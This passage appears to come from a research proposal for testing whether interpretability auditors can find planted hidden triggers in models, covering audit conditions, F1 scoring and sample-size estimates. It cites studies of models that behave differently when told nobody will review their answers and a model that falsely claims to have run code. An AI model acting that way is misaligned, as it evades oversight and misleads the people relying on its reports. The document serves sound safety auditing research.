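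Zhong and colleagues' results show that auditors can fail on complicated rules made of familiar parts. Unnamed categories will usually need longer descriptions than categories like "dogs", so researchers can't fully match the two on length. They could add some triggers that take many words to describe but have familiar parts, such as "a dog lying on grass beside a bicycle", and compare unnamed categories with triggers that need about as many words.

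Each condition should use the same mixture of training methods, because the method can affect how well an auditing tool works. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, an activation oracle, which answers questions about a model's activations, led to the right behaviour 41% of the time for models trained directly and 16% of the time for models that learned the same behaviour from another model's answers. Researchers should also check that training hasn't damaged the models' general abilities, because *How to train your model organism* found that such damage was related to how well some tools worked.

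### Four kinds of audit

Each model would undergo four separate audits by auditors who didn't know its condition. They would know that the model sometimes mentions the tide, and would have to report when it does so. Telling them about the behaviour keeps the study focused on categories.

One auditor would use concept vectors from a fixed list of several hundred English concepts. Someone who had not seen the triggers would have to write the list. Parisini and colleagues compared fixed lists with SAEs on artificial data, where they controlled how the concepts missing from the list related to those on it. A similar pilot could show whether the list was long enough to be useful. A second auditor would use an SAE with automated labels, and a third would use an NLA or another free-text tool. The training data for these tools should contain trigger pictures at the same rate in every condition.

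The remaining auditor would see only pictures and the model's answers, but would still have to form a category. So if all four audits did badly on compact unnamed categories, the difficulty would lie with the auditors rather than with concept-based tools. If only the SAE and free-text audits did badly, the problem would probably be the words those tools produce.

Behavioural audits can also fail simply because the auditor never tries the right input. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, planted five behaviours that appeared only when the instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. Ten methods of drawing the behaviours out, with 100 answers each per model, failed to distinguish these models from harmless ones. Kane and colleagues then trained a small part of each model on blatant examples of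 a behaviour, and the models that already had the behaviour learned it faster. An auditor can use this method without knowing the trigger, but it doesn't reveal what the trigger is. The proposed study would avoid the problem by giving all four auditors the same pool of pictures and the same number of tries.

Language models could do most of the audits, but people would need to repeat a sample of them, because the three views are about what people can understand. A model auditor might do better than people on unnamed categories, or worse if it uses fewer labels.

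After the audits, participants would spend half an hour sorting pictures by whether they belong to the trigger category, and would be told after each one whether they were right. They would then sort new pictures without feedback. A control group would practise on an unrelated category before taking the same final test. The study of chess grandmasters had no such group. Nobody would have to describe the category in words at this stage.

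### Scoring the reports

A report would count as a discovery if the model mentioned the tide much more often for the kind of picture the report described than for other pictures. This standard is lenient, so the study also needs to measure how well the report predicts the model's behaviour. A person who had seen only the report would mark which of 1,000 new pictures should set off the behaviour. Zhong and colleagues used a similar arrangement, in which one language model wrote a rule and another applied it. Human readers are safer because two language models might share a private meaning that people would miss, as happened with "lack".

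*Precision* is the share of marked pictures that belong to the true trigger, and *recall* is the share of trigger pictures that the reader marked. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 pictures are blue, 120 of those are light blue, and the true trigger is light blue. An auditor reports "blue". The table compares this report with two others she might have written, using invented figures for how a reader would apply each one.

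| Report | Pictures marked | Of these, light blue | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" | 300 | 120 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| "Sky" | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| "Pale or light blue" | 130 | 115 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

"Blue" predicts the behaviour poorly, since 180 of the 300 pictures it covers have no effect. It still looks right, because every picture that sets off the behaviour is blue, and it would count as a discovery. Ordinary accuracy would hide the problem, because "blue" gives the right prediction for 82% of the pictures, even though a report that the model never mentions the tide would be right for 88%.

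F1 also depends on how common the trigger is. If half the test pictures were light blue and the rest kept their present proportions, the same report would score about 0.91. This is another reason to keep the trigger's share equal in every condition.

The direction of the errors also distinguishes drift towards the basic level from random mistakes. An auditor who drifts this way will report "dogs" both when the trigger is beagles, which gives high recall and low precision, and when it is animals, which gives high precision and low recall.

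Scoring descriptions on new pictures is worthwhile because a convincing description can easily be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 computer science students groups of pictures on which a model had made mistakes, and asked them to describe where it fails. Of the 136 testable descriptions, 51% named a kind of picture on which the model was at least 20 percentage points less accurate. Descriptions that fitted more of the pictures the students saw were no more likely to be right.

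### How many models it would take

The number of models depends on how large a difference the study needs to detect. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates in two conditions and $\bar{p}$ is their average, the number needed in each condition is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the true rates are equal, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The study would need about 39 models per condition (234 in all) to tell 80% success from 50%, and about 138 per condition (828 in all) to tell 80% from 65%. Zhong and colleagues used 720 models, so a study on this scale seems feasible with small models, although training an SAE for each one would take a lot of compute.

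These figures are for a single comparison. If researchers compared the basic level with each of the other five conditions and reduced the false-alarm rate to 1% for each comparison, they would need about 58 and 206 models per condition instead.

The models also have to use different categories. Thirty-nine models that all responded to beagles would show how hard beagles are to find, but little about narrow categories in general. If three models shared each category and their results had a correlation of 0.5, the study would need twice as many models. Finding 39 categories that have a name in another language but not in English might be the hardest part.

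A finding of no difference would be weak evidence unless the study were large. With 39 models per condition and 80% success in both, the uncertainty in the difference would be about 18 percentage points in either direction. With 138 models per condition, it would be about 9 points.

### What each view predicts

| View | Before teaching | After teaching | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
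| Human categories limit audits | Auditors find compact unnamed categories less often than named ones of equal length | Little improvement, if the limit is a deep one | Equal success on named and unnamed categories |
| Models and people share categories | Few compact unnamed categories exist, and auditors describe those in phrases | Little left to learn | Many such categories, and a large gap in success |
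| People can learn the concepts they lack | A gap between named and unnamed categories | The gap mostly closes, except for arbitrary mixtures | No more improvement than in the control group |

The modest version of the argument for a limit makes the same predictions as the view that people can learn, but it also predicts that errors will lean toward the basic level and that auditors who speak Korean will do better on the *kkita* category. If auditors failed as often on long, familiar categories as on unnamed ones, complexity would explain the failures better than human category structure.

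The results could support different views for different tools. For example, audits using fixed lists might do badly on every category without an English name, while free-text audits do nearly as well on those categories as on "dogs". Auditors could then avoid the limit by switching tools, so it would make little sense to call it a limit on concept-based audits in general.

### Weak points of the design

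Planted categories may differ from the ones models learn in ordinary training. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether this is true of their blindspots. Casper and colleagues warn that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong, which could make them easier to find than natural faults. As a check, researchers could add a few natural behaviours. Kane and colleagues studied two: apparent distress in Google's Gemma 3, and false claims by Alibaba's Qwen3.6 that it had run code. Nobody knows the exact trigger for either, but a reader could still use an audit report to predict when each behaviour will occur.

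Training could also make the two conditions more alike. A model that learns to respond to an arbitrary mixture may develop a single direction for it, which would make the mixture compact. Researchers should therefore measure compactness again after training. If the mixtures had become as compact as the unnamed clusters, the two conditions would no longer test different things.

The hardest problem is that experimenters can plant only what they can specify. They can use examples to specify a category that nobody can describe, because a program can decide which pictures belong to a cluster even if nobody can say what the pictures have in common. Hewitt and colleagues did something similar when they trained a word for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability. But a program can pick out only categories that some available model or measurement already distinguishes.

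Choosing clusters from a separate model narrows the range further because it excludes categories that only the audited model has. Those categories may be the hardest for people to interpret, as they were in vision models, so the study would probably underestimate any limit. Researchers could add a group of categories from the audited model's own activations, but this might give the SAE an unfair advantage.
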